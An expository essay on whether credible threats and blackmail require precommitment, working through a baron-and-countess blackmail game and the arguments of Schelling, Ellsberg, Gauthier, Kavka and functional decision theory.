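# Whether credible threats need precommitment, and whether blackmail can be defined without it

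## The question and a simple blackmail game

In decision theory, blackmail often means extracting money or some other concession by threatening harm. Lawyers usually reserve the word for threats such as revealing damaging information, but the broader sense also covers threats by kidnappers and nuclear powers. A calm victim can see reason to doubt many of these threats, because carrying them out would hurt the blackmailer too and gain him nothing once the victim has refused. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the threatener must first commit himself to carrying out the threat. People still disagree about whether a rational agent needs to make this commitment, and about whether a definition of blackmail should mention it.

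Both disagreements surfaced in July 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum where members often write about decision theory. In *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a blackmailer as someone who makes a precommitment, binding himself in advance to act against his own interest unless the victim gives way. Armstrong wanted a definition because he hoped to design decision theories (general procedures for choosing) that would resist blackmail but still be able to negotiate, which is hard without a way to distinguish blackmail from negotiation.

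Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, replied in the comments, "Precommitment should not be a feature of rational agents." He thought that anyone who could define blackmail "in a land of no precommitments" would have a pretty good definition. Armstrong answered that even without precommitments "you can have options available that would play the same role". Yudkowsky posted nothing further in the thread.

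His remark conflates a claim about agents with a claim about a definition. Whether a rational agent must bind himself before a costly threat will work depends on what one thinks he would do after a refusal. A definition of blackmail, however, has to separate it from ordinary hard bargaining, and binding might not be part of that difference even if every blackmailer relied on it. Nobody would define bank robbery by the getaway car, even if every robber used one. Still, if ideal agents can make costly threats work without binding themselves, a definition that requires binding will miss their blackmail.

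Armstrong's reply bears mostly on the definition. Removing the word "precommitment" achieves little if a blackmailer can get the same effect from options that nobody would call by that name. Yudkowsky hinted at how to define blackmail without the word. Armstrong had imagined a mild blackmailer who would return some compromising letters in exchange for an evening's conversation. Yudkowsky still counted this as blackmail because, if publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, he would not bother to do it in a world where the victim ignored such threats. That test compares two situations and does not depend on anyone binding himself.

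### The baron and the countess

A small game from Armstrong's earlier post, *The Blackmail Equation*, makes the problem exact. Armstrong credits the underlying model to Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess have had an affair. He wants money from her and can reveal the affair if he doesn't get it, though the scandal would ruin him too. She moves first and either pays or refuses. After seeing her choice, he either reveals the affair or stays silent. The payoffs below measure how good each outcome is for each of them, with the baron's listed first.

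| | Baron stays silent | Baron reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Countess pays** | (10, −10) | (−90, −110) |
| **Countess refuses** | (0, 0) | (−100, −100) |

Two facts generate the whole table. Revelation costs each of them 100, and payment moves 10 from her to him.

Ellsberg described a game with this structure in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. He saw the same difficulty, that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off.

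We can predict what the baron and the countess will do by working backward from his final choice. If she has refused to pay, he gets 0 for silence and −100 for revelation, so he stays silent. If she has paid, he gets 10 for silence and −90 for revelation, so he again stays silent. The countess can work this out before she moves. Paying would leave her with −10 and refusing would leave her with 0, so she refuses, he stays silent, and both end up with 0.

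This method is called backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player does what is best for him at each point. Under this method, a threat is credible when the victim has good reason to expect the threatener to carry it out if she refuses. The countess has no such reason, however large or small the baron's loss would be. If he lost only 1 instead of 100 by carrying out the threat, he would still prefer silence, and she would still refuse.

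The most familiar solution concept, Nash equilibrium, does not give this result. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only his own. Suppose the countess plans to pay, and the baron plans to reveal the affair if and only if she refuses. If she refused instead, her payoff would fall from −10 to −100. The baron already gets 10, his highest possible payoff. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the successful blackmail is a Nash equilibrium, even though the baron would abandon his plan if she refused.

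Nash equilibrium requires players to choose well only along the path that play actually takes, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains. The countess pays, so the baron never has to act on his plan for a refusal, and the equilibrium doesn't require that plan to be a good choice, even though it is the only reason she pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes more generally that moves off the path matter because they help determine which path the players take.

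In 1965 Reinhard Selten published a remedy, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which the Academy traces to Schelling's work on commitment. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain by changing his strategy at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The baron's plan to reveal after a refusal fails this test. So does another Nash equilibrium of the same game, in which he plans to reveal only if she *pays*, so she refuses. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is the one that backward induction found, in which she refuses and he would stay silent whatever she did.

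All of this assumes that the players know everything relevant about their situation and use it. The countess, for example, knows that the baron dreads the scandal as much as she does. If she suspected that he no longer cared about it, she would be playing a different game.

### Choosing the rule before the act

Now suppose that before the countess chooses, the baron can commit to a rule for what he will do in each case, and she learns the rule. *The Blackmail Equation* gives nicknames to his four possible rules.

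| The baron's rule | If she pays | If she refuses | Her better choice | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-word | silent | silent | refuse (0 against −10) | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | refuse (−100 against −110) | (−100, −100) |
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | silent | refuse (0 against −110) | (0, 0) |
| Blackmail | silent | reveal | pay (−10 against −100) | (10, −10) |

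Only the last rule earns the baron anything, so he picks it. The countess compares −10 with −100 and pays.

Backward induction also produced this answer, which is subgame perfect. The baron is as rational as before, but the game now has an extra first move, and he never faces the choice between 0 and −100 that used to undermine his threat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences solves a military case in the same way. Two countries dispute a territory, and one can commit itself to mobilise if and only if the other does. It makes the commitment, the other country sees it, and neither mobilises.

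The baron has made a commitment, meaning anything that fixes a later choice, or changes its payoffs, so that someone will do what they would otherwise prefer not to do. It is also a precommitment, because he makes it before the countess chooses and in order to influence her choice. For instance, he might leave proof of the affair with an agent who has orders to publish it on Friday unless the money has arrived.

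The baron has to act after the countess so that he can respond to what she does, but he has to settle his rule before she acts, and she must believe he will follow it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on threats between states, requires such a commitment to be both observable and irreversible. If the baron can call off the agent on Thursday night, he is back to choosing between 0 and −100, and the countess knows which he will choose. If his orders are secret, they bind him but don't influence her. Slantchev's example of a secret commitment is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a doomsday machine and fail to tell the Americans.

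Once the baron has committed to his threat, it doesn't matter how much carrying it out would hurt him, because the countess pays and he never has to do it. Armstrong notes that he could just as well vow to reveal the affair, burn down his palace and boil himself in tar. A loss of 1 was enough to make the threat worthless in the game without commitment, but here the baron could threaten something that would lose him a million and still gain 10. He could also demand more than 10, since the countess will pay any sum below 100 to avoid the scandal.

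One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* complained that it is extremely hard to commit credibly to something one would clearly rather not do, and that Armstrong had assumed away most of the difficulty. That seems right as a description of the game, in which only the baron can commit, and he can do so at will. If the countess could bind herself to refuse, and the baron learned of it before he had fixed his own rule, his best option would be to keep quiet and take 0.

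### Punishing refusal and keeping quiet after payment

"Pay me or I'll tell" contains a threat and a promise. The baron says he will reveal the affair if she refuses, and implies that he will keep it quiet if she pays. Political scientists who study coercion between states call the second part an assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that coercion needs both a credible threat of punishment and a credible assurance of restraint, and that assurances have only recently received the attention they deserve.

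The countess's numbers show how the two combine. Let *p* be the probability, as she sees it, that the baron reveals the affair if she refuses, and *q* the probability that he reveals it even though she has paid. Refusing then gives her −100*p* on average, and paying gives her −10 − 100*q*. She does better to pay when

*p* − *q* > 0.1.

So the threat need not be certain. If she fully trusts him to keep quiet once paid, a little more than one chance in ten of exposure if she refuses is enough. The Academy makes the same point about its two countries, where committing to retaliate with a sufficiently high probability is enough. But even a fearsome threat earns him no money if she expects exposure either way, as she does under the blabbermouth rule, where *p* and *q* both equal 1.

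In the baron's game, revelation costs him 100 whether or not she has paid, so without any commitment he stays silent in both cases, and *p* and *q* are both 0. His threat is therefore not credible, but his promise to stay silent if she pays is. Slantchev observes that someone who makes a threat loses something if it fails, while someone who makes a promise loses something if it succeeds, since he then has to deliver. The baron's promise is slightly unusual because he loses nothing by keeping it, as he prefers silence anyway.

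In a variant of the game, the countess has reason to doubt the baron's silence rather than his threat. Suppose a newspaper offers him 150 for the story. If she refuses to pay, he now gets 50 by revealing and 0 by staying silent, so he will reveal. His statement that he will do so has become a warning, a true report of what will then be in his interest, and it needs no commitment. But the newspaper's offer still stands after she pays, when revealing brings him 60 and silence only 10. The countess expects exposure whatever she does, so she keeps her money. Reid Pauly, in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to his 2025 book on coercion, calls this sort of trap the assurance dilemma: what coercers do to make their threats more believable tends to undermine the assurance that goes with them. The baron's blackmail rule avoids the dilemma because it commits him to reveal only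 if she refuses.

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, study a threatener who can commit neither to punish a refusal nor to hold back after a payment. They find that he can extract no money if carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, as with the unbound baron. If carrying it out would benefit him, his success depends on whether he can repeat the threat after a payment.

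The baron's game ends after a single demand, so the only worry about the assurance it leaves out is repeated demands. In a comment on Armstrong's 2013 post, twanvl pointed out that a blackmailer who has been paid can demand money again, and that handing over the letters proves little because he may have kept copies. According to *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions*, a paper on the law of threats, a victim who expects another demand will not pay the first time. A baron who cannot bind himself would gain nothing from a second demand, because his threat would be as empty as before. But a baron who can bind himself once might do so again, so the countess has reason not to pay her 10 unless his original commitment also rules out a second demand.

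## Why Schelling tied costly threats to commitment

The baron's threat worked because the game let him fix his rule before the countess moved. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that people who make costly threats in real life need a substitute for that first move. His argument, in the book's second chapter, "An Essay on Bargaining", starts with haggling. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it, so the seller has little reason to believe him when he says he will not go above $16,000. The buyer's best course is to make it true, for example by placing a large, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more. He gains by having fewer choices, and Schelling thought that costly threats depend on the same paradox.

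### Threats with and without an incentive behind them

Some threats need no commitment device because the speaker would want to carry them out anyway. Schelling proposed calling these "warnings" in a later chapter. The baron with a newspaper's offer in hand is giving a warning, and so is a shopkeeper who says he will match a rival's price cut. A landowner is also giving a warning if he tells a trespasser that he will call the police, but he is making a threat if he says he will shoot.

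In the harder cases, the threatener has no incentive to carry out the threatened act "either before the event or after". Schelling's examples include bumping a car that will not give way and calling a costly strike over a few cents in wages. Once the other driver has refused to yield, a collision brings the threatener only losses. Such a threat fails unless the threatener can "rearrange or display his own incentives" so that the victim sees the threatener would have a reason to carry it out.

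The threatener does have a reason to bind himself, because he never has to carry out a threat that works, as the baron's game showed. The more certain he is to punish a refusal, the less likely he is to have to, so a threat cannot be too large in itself. Schelling remarked that threatening prison for overtime parking would be superfluous, but that the severity would weaken the threat only if drivers found the penalty too awful to believe.

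This conclusion assumes that victims never refuse by mistake. Three chapters later, Schelling allowed for the chance that a player blunders or misjudges the other's payoffs, and then it matters again how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. In the baron's game, the baron gains 10 if his threat succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. If one countess in ten refused despite knowing his rule, he would lose 1 on average by threatening (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100), so he would do better not to threaten.

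Schelling also rejected the view, found in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the victim more than the threatener. In his example, a man at breakfast threatens to blow his brains out on your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. Whether you give it to him depends on whether you know he has arranged things so that he must carry out the threat, just as it would if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, gives the more familiar case of pedestrians who stop trucks by walking in front of them.

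### How a threatener can commit himself

A threatener can be believed without committing himself. He can lie about his costs, or pretend that he has foolishly underestimated them. He can also pretend to want revenge so badly that he doesn't care about them, although Schelling thought this option most readily available to people who really are vengeful. "Otherwise," Schelling wrote, "he must find a way to commit himself."

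A threatener can commit himself by staking his reputation with onlookers or with the victim. If he and the victim will deal with each other again, he can argue that he would have to punish a refusal now to teach the victim a lesson.

He can also sign a contract with a third party. Schelling suggested that a defence treaty with a weak nation may commit a strong one in this way, by ridding it of "an embarrassing freedom of choice". The house buyer's bet shows the weakness of such contracts. The seller can offer the person on the other side of the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. If that person refuses, the seller can threaten to accept $16,000, which would leave that person with nothing. A contract therefore often just moves the negotiation to the third party, and it binds best when the third party is hard to reach.

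An agent can make a costly threat credible if his salary depends on carrying it out and he bears none of the resulting costs. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. Schelling also mentioned giving sadists the authority to punish.

Finally, the threatener can give up the power to retreat. A driver can speed up until he cannot stop, and a state can station a small force where it could not escape. *The Art of Commitment* describes how Xenophon, facing an attack, placed his Greek soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine, so the enemy could not expect them to run.

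Schelling used a doctrine from accident law to explain what these methods have in common. If one party can no longer prevent a collision and the other still can, the law holds the second party responsible because he had the "last clear chance". In bargaining, the aim is to leave that chance with the other side and make sure they know it. A driver who visibly cannot stop leaves the other driver to choose between yielding and crashing.

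If the victim refuses anyway, the threat has lost its purpose, and both sides would like to undo the commitment. A victim who foresees this will look for loopholes. Schelling therefore advised threateners to leave themselves as little discretion as possible and to attach their threats to visible acts, even arbitrary ones. He also recommended breaking a large threat into small steps where possible. As an example of a badly drafted threat, he cited the American agency running the Marshall Plan, which said in 1950 that it would reward countries with sound policies and penalise others by adjusting their aid. The agency had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had adjusted them.

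### Why the commitment has to be conditional

Schelling used a game between two players, North and East, to show what a threatener must commit himself to. North chooses A or α, and East chooses B or β. Schelling plotted the outcomes as points on a graph, without numbers. The payoffs below fit his description, with North's listed first.

| | East chooses B | East chooses β |
|---|---|---|
| **North chooses A** | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |
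| **North chooses α** | (3, 2) | (1, 1) |

In the status quo, North plays A and East plays B. North would like to switch to α, which would give him 3 instead of 2 and East 2 instead of 3. East threatens to reply with β, which would leave each of them with only 1. But once North has switched, East gets 2 from B and only 1 from β, so the threat is not credible if East is still free to choose.

Committing to β outright would not help East. North would choose α, because 1 is better than 0, and East would get 1. If East committed to B outright, North would again choose α, and East would get 2. East can protect the status quo only by committing to a *response*, choosing β if North switches and B if North does not. North then gets 1 by switching and 2 by staying, so he stays. For the same reason, the baron gained nothing from the blabbermouth rule, which bound him to reveal the affair whatever the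 countess did.

The same game shows how weakness can protect a victim. Suppose North's payoff from the status quo falls from 2 to 0.5. Now he would switch even if he expected punishment, since 1 is better than 0.5. East has no reason to make a threat that would not work, so North switches and gets 3, which is more than the 2 he originally got from the status quo.

In another variant, East would be tempted to exploit North even after North complied, so North would end up worse off by complying than by refusing and being punished. A threat alone is not enough here, because East has to commit himself to act against his own interest in both cases, by punishing North if North refuses and by not exploiting North if North complies.

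The second commitment is a promise, which can be as hard to make as a threat. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. If the prisoner has done something that would expose him to blackmail, he can confess it to the kidnapper. If he hasn't, he can do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. Either way, the kidnapper could then expose him if he talked, which makes his promise of silence believable.

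### How two harmless games make extortion possible

Combining two games can also make extortion possible, even if neither game alone contains a usable threat. Schelling again gave only graphs, and these numbers have the features he described.

| | First game: B | First game: β | Second game: B | Second game: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 4) | (3, 2) | (10, 10) | (5, 5) |
| **α** | (2, 3) | (4, 1) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

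In the first game North does better with α whatever East does, and East does better with B whatever North does, so they end at (2, 3). East would prefer North to choose A but has no way to threaten him, because replying to α with β would raise North's payoff to 4. In the second game both players want the combination of A and B, so they get 10 each without needing to discuss it.

Now suppose North and East face both games together. East commits himself to choosing β in the second game unless North chooses A in the first. If North refuses, he gets 2 from the first game and 5 from the second, a total of 7. If he gives in, he gets 1 and 10, a total of 11. He gives in, and East's total rises from 13 to 14. East needed the commitment because carrying out the threat would have reduced his payoff by 5. If North had committed himself first, he could have used the second game against East in the same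 way.

In Schelling's practical example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, and one threatens to change some other tariff as punishment. If the other country's delegates are authorized to discuss only cheese and automobiles, the first country has to save the threat for another occasion. North could similarly hand each game to a separate agent whose pay depended only on that game.

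The order of play also matters. If the players finish the second game first, East has nothing left to threaten North with. Oddly, North loses this protection if he can commit himself, because East can then threaten to choose β in the second game unless North commits beforehand to A in the first.

### What the victim can do

The victim's best defence is to act before anyone has made the threat, because the threatener then has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. If the victim cannot act yet, he can commit himself to acting, and a threat can no longer change what he does. Schelling's everyday examples include police officers who carry numbered traffic tickets that nobody can erase. Once an officer has written down the licence number, which he can do before speaking to the driver, it is too late for the driver to threaten him. Time locks on bank vaults protect staff similarly.

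A victim can also avoid hearing the threat. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home, and a kidnapper who can't reach the family can't collect a ransom. Schelling suggested a law that would immediately confine all the friends and relatives of a kidnapping victim, though he conceded that it might be impractical. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a forum post of passages from the book, quotes his point that a sufficiently severe and certain penalty for *paying* blackmail can protect a potential victim. Such a penalty makes paying worse than refusing, so the blackmailer has nothing to gain by asking.

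All of these defences depend on timing. Schelling wrote that it does no good to be sceptical or out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat the sender is already bound to carry out. If the victim commits to refusing at the same moment as the threatener commits to punishing, the refusal and the punishment both happen. Fear of this may discourage either of them from committing at all.

### Ellsberg's bank robber

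Ellsberg was working on the same problem in his 1959 lecture. According to Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, the lecture opened with a robbery in New York the previous December. A grey-haired woman passed a bank teller a note saying that the glass in front of her held acid, and that she would throw it in his face unless he filled a bag with money. He gave her $3,420. Carrying out the threat would have been against her interest, because attacking the teller could have brought her a much heavier sentence.

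Casselman supplied numbers for the teller's losses, to illustrate Ellsberg's method.

| | Robber accepts the outcome | Robber punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Teller resists** | 0 | 100 |
| **Teller complies** | 20 | 20 |

By the countess's reasoning, the teller should comply if he thinks the chance of acid after a refusal is above one fifth (20 out of 100). Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. The countess's threshold was one tenth, because the baron asked for less in proportion to the harm he threatened. The table gives the teller the same loss whether or not the robber punishes him after he complies, so it leaves out any fear that she will take the money and throw the acid anyway.

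So the robber has to push the teller's estimate above the critical risk, and Ellsberg listed four main ways to do it. A blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably. He can put up a forfeit that he will lose if he backs down. He can make the victim unsure what would be rational for the blackmailer to do. Or he can appear irrational, or be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

Binding oneself and putting up a forfeit are commitments, since they remove a choice or change its payoff. The other techniques work without commitment. A teller who does not know what the robber stands to lose cannot work backward from the robber's last move, and a teller who thinks the robber is mad will not try. Schelling had similarly observed that a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. But Ellsberg gave these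 methods as much prominence as commitment, and because payoffs and risks are estimated subjectively, he concluded that successful blackmail is an art and lies beyond the scope of logic.

### Whether commitment is part of a threat

Schelling's wording leaves unclear whether a threat *is* a commitment or only needs one. "An Essay on Bargaining" calls a costly threat "ineffectual" unless the threatener changes or displays his incentives, which implies that an ineffectual threat is still a threat. Schelling's formal definition, in the fifth chapter, does not mention commitment. A threatener asserts that, if the other party behaves in a certain way, he will do something he would "manifestly prefer not to do" when the time came. Yet Schelling then describes the threat as a surrender of choice, and argues that without a commitment, "real or fake", a threat could work only by the power of suggestion.

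The words "or fake" show that Schelling counts a bluffer as making a threat, even though the bluffer has surrendered nothing. On the most consistent reading, a threat needs commitment, or a convincing appearance of it, to succeed. He used the stronger language when he was treating threats as moves, meaning actions that change the game. A bare assertion is not a move in that sense because it changes no payoffs.

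In a footnote to the same chapter, Schelling notes that if the threatener commits himself first and speaks afterwards, the commitment has already changed his incentives, and his announcement is "in effect, a 'warning'". By Friday morning, a baron who has irrevocably instructed his agent is telling the countess the truth about what will happen. We could not tell him from the landowner who says he will call the police by looking only at his incentives at that moment; we would also have to ask why he gave the instructions.

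Neither chapter defines blackmail, and commitment alone could not define it, because the house buyer also commits himself without blackmailing anyone. Schelling used the phrase "purely extortionate threats" for threats to do something unconnected to the matter in dispute. He wrote that, as far as the first of the two joined games is concerned, East might as well threaten to burn North's house down.

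### The objection from standard game theory

Field (2014) argues in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that this account of deterrence does not follow from standard non-cooperative game theory if players are assumed, as usual, to be rational and to care only about their own payoffs. John von Neumann, one of the theory's founders, saw the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Rational, selfish players will attack if they play the game once. The Cold War powers did not, and Field notes that people in laboratory experiments also cooperate in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas at rates the theory cannot explain. He concludes that deterrence works only between players who are not strictly rational and selfish, and who infer this about each other. He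 also cites a review by Anatol Rapoport, who did not think the book should be judged as a contribution to game theory in the specialist's sense.

Part of this objection fails. Field's Prisoner's Dilemma assumes that a first strike has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or his will to retaliate. If devastating retaliation were certain, players would hold back out of self-interest. A commitment changes the game in this way, and backward induction then gives the result Schelling claimed, as it did for the baron. Schelling complained that the formal theory of his day abstracted from communication and enforcement, and so left out the moves that make a commitment possible. The Royal Swedish Academy's view that Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium grew out of Schelling's work also counts against the idea that this work lay outside the theory.

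The objection is stronger where nobody can make retaliation certain. A government that has just suffered a nuclear attack may have little to gain from striking back, and announcing beforehand that it will do so does not change that. Schelling conceded that "there is no simple, universal way for persons or nations to assume commitments". He thought that in practice the subject was mainly an empirical one about who can commit himself, how, and with what assurance that the other side will understand. His theory explains what a commitment would be worth to the baron, but not how he could make one. If he can't, he may still get his money from a countess who doubts that he is coldly rational. Field thinks the nuclear powers deterred each other in this way, which is close to the last technique on Ellsberg's list.

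## Whether a rational agent needs to bind itself

Schelling thought the baron needed a device because the countess could foresee that he would stay silent if she refused. Yudkowsky's remark that precommitment "should not be a feature of rational agents" implies that a fully rational baron would not have this problem. Yudkowsky gave no argument for the remark in the thread, but the most natural one has three steps.

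1. It is sometimes better, beforehand, to bind oneself to a later act.
2. A rational agent does whatever he would have wanted to bind himself to do.
3. So a rational agent gains nothing by binding himself.

Almost nobody disputes step 1. The baron gains 10 by binding himself, and *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, makes the same point about a blackmail victim. In its example, an almost perfect predictor called Omega knows something embarrassing about you and wants $100 to keep it quiet. Making the threat costs Omega a little, so it threatens only people it expects to pay. If you could force your future self not to pay, Omega would never threaten you. The post then suggests a "generalized precommitment" for all such situations, which is close to step 2.

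That phrase suggests that part of the dispute is about wording. Someone who accepts step 2 can say either that he has no use for precommitments or that he has already made every useful one. The substantive disagreement is about what a rational agent would choose when the time comes to act and nothing forces his choice.

A puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, and that David Gauthier retells in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), shows why step 2 is attractive. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes then that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and he doesn't care whether you drink. By eight o'clock the money is either in your account or it isn't, and drinking will only make you ill.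 Kavka concluded that drinking would be irrational, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention.

Gauthier disagreed. Suppose you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight, and the scholar would accept this as proof that you intend to drink it. Most people would put up with that for a million dollars. But you could get the same money without the unpleasant night by deciding to drink the toxin and then drinking it. Gauthier argued that if drinking is irrational, a rational person has to get around his own rationality to get what he wants.

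### Judging acts and judging policies

Causal decision theory is the most popular theory of rational choice among philosophers who reject step 2. It evaluates each option by its possible consequences, weighted by their probability. It implies that the baron should stay silent after a refusal, for the same reason as in backward induction. A baron who follows this theory can still accept step 1. He would pay for a device beforehand because he knows what he would choose without one.

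Other theories evaluate policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation, and require the agent to follow the best one. The best known is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017. Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed their paper, explains the difference in his commentary *On Functional Decision Theory* with a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard test case. A demon puts $1,000 in one transparent box. She puts $1 million in a second transparent box if she has predicted that you will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. She is nearly always right. If you can see the million, then under causal decision theory you should take both boxes, because that gets you an extra $1,000 and you can no longer change what is in them.

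Under functional decision theory, you should ask what would have happened if the theory had recommended taking both boxes. The demon would probably have foreseen your choice and left the second box empty. So you should take only the second box, even though you can see the $1,000 you are leaving behind. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out what would follow if their theory made a different recommendation, and that they acknowledge this as the main open question.

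The baron's game is a harsher test, because his threat can fail. Suppose the countess knows how he makes decisions but has a 5 per cent chance of refusing by mistake. A policy of threatening her and carrying out the threat if she refuses earns him 4.5 on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). If his policy is to stay silent after a refusal, she doesn't pay and he gets 0. He would therefore have wanted to bind himself to reveal, as he would whenever the chance of a mistaken refusal was below one in eleven.

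If she refuses, step 2 requires the baron to reveal the affair and take −100. By then he knows that he has been unlucky, that the threat has failed, and that revealing will gain him nothing. A defender of step 2 can reply that a baron who would make an exception at this point could never have expected the 4.5. That is true, and it is a reason to want to be a baron who reveals, but it is disputed whether it is also a reason to reveal.

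### Gauthier's two answers

Gauthier defended both answers to this question, ten years apart. MacIntosh (2013) summarises the earlier theory, from 1984, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*. An intention is rational if forming it gives the agent the best prospects, and an act is rational if it was rational to intend it. For example, a superpower that wants as few people as possible to be harmed might be able to deter a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Forming that intention is rational because it makes an attack less likely. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating is also rational on this theory, even though it only adds to the harm.

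MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs one of Gauthier's arguments: nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, and it is rational to intend to retaliate, so retaliating must be rational. But one could equally argue that retaliating is irrational, so nobody can rationally intend it. MacIntosh also reports an objection by Mark Vorobej that applies even if we judge dispositions instead of acts: a retaliatory disposition is best before the attack, but a peaceful one is best after it. Gauthier answered that a rational agent does not choose his disposition afresh at every moment, since a disposition he would drop after an attack could not deter anyone. MacIntosh replied that after the attack it would also be best to be the kind of agent who does choose afresh. Brams and Kilgour, in a note on the 1984 paper, thought that Gauthier's reasoning about deterrence made sense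 only if precommitments ensured that the threat would be carried out.

*Assure and Threaten* revises the theory, starting with promises. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning the help once he has received it. If the farmer chooses each act by its consequences and the neighbour knows this, each will harvest alone.

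Gauthier thinks that the farmer can rationally assure his neighbour of help and then keep his word. He should keep a commitment if doing so leaves him better off than if he had made no commitment. Helping in return meets this condition because a joint harvest is better for him than harvesting alone. By the same test, someone who offers $100 for an object and later realises that the seller would have taken $50 should still pay if the object is worth $100 to him. But someone may break a promise to meet an acquaintance if he made it forgetting that he needed the time to prepare for an important interview, because keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

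Threats normally fail this test. In Gauthier's example, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one proposes to stop contributing. The other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair, although he would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he loses a lane he would have kept if he had never made the threat, so he should not carry it out. The baron is in the same position if the countess refuses, since revealing gives him −100 and he would have had 0 if he had never threatened her. Gauthier adds that a rational person who foresees this cannot sincerely make the threat.

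The two cases differ in what the agent has learned by the time he must act. The farmer has to keep his word only if the neighbour has helped, and so only if his assurance has worked, whereas the baron has to carry out his threat only if it has failed. Gauthier had come to think that he was wrong to ignore this information in his earlier theory, and he admitted that the change was "somewhat embarrassing" because he had defended the rationality of deterrence more than once.

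When the newspaper offers 150 for the baron's story, the revised theory lets him solve the assurance dilemma without a device. If he makes no deal with the countess, he sells the story and ends up with 50. Suppose he asks her for 60 to keep quiet. After she has paid, he has 60 if he stays silent and 110 if he talks. A baron who follows causal decision theory will talk, so she won't pay. A baron who follows Gauthier's test will keep quiet, because 60 is more than the 50 he would have had without the promise. The countess then loses 60 instead of 100, so she pays. He still could not make the original, costly threat.

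Gauthier's test can leave an agent worse off even when it is applied to promises. Suppose that exchanging help will be worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, and that he gets 5 if they work alone. The exchange is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise his help whatever happens. But if the exchange turns out to be worth nothing to him, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so the test permits him to break it. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns his help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 from working alone. He therefore expects only 8 from the exchange (0.8 × 10) and works alone.

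To avoid this result, Gauthier allows an agent to judge a commitment as part of a wider policy. A firm may have a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. Retaliating may be rational even when it loses money on a particular occasion, as long as the firm is still better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose the baron knows many people's secrets, each payment brings him 10, and carrying out one failed threat costs him 100. He can rationally carry out that threat if his policy earns him more than ten payments.

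Gauthier still excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could ever gain him. In the game with commitment, by contrast, the baron could risk a million to gain 10 because he expected never to carry out the threat. Without a commitment device, he would need more than a hundred thousand such payments to cover the loss. So on Gauthier's later view, step 2 holds for many promises and some repeated threats, but a rational agent still has a use for a device when making a risky promise or a single threat that he would lose by carrying out.

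### Right to intend, wrong to do

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff. Retaliating would kill millions of innocent people without sufficient purpose. Kavka argues that it may be right for the nation to form the intention but wrong to act on it. His paradoxes are mainly about morality, but he also makes a point about rationality that applies equally to the baron.

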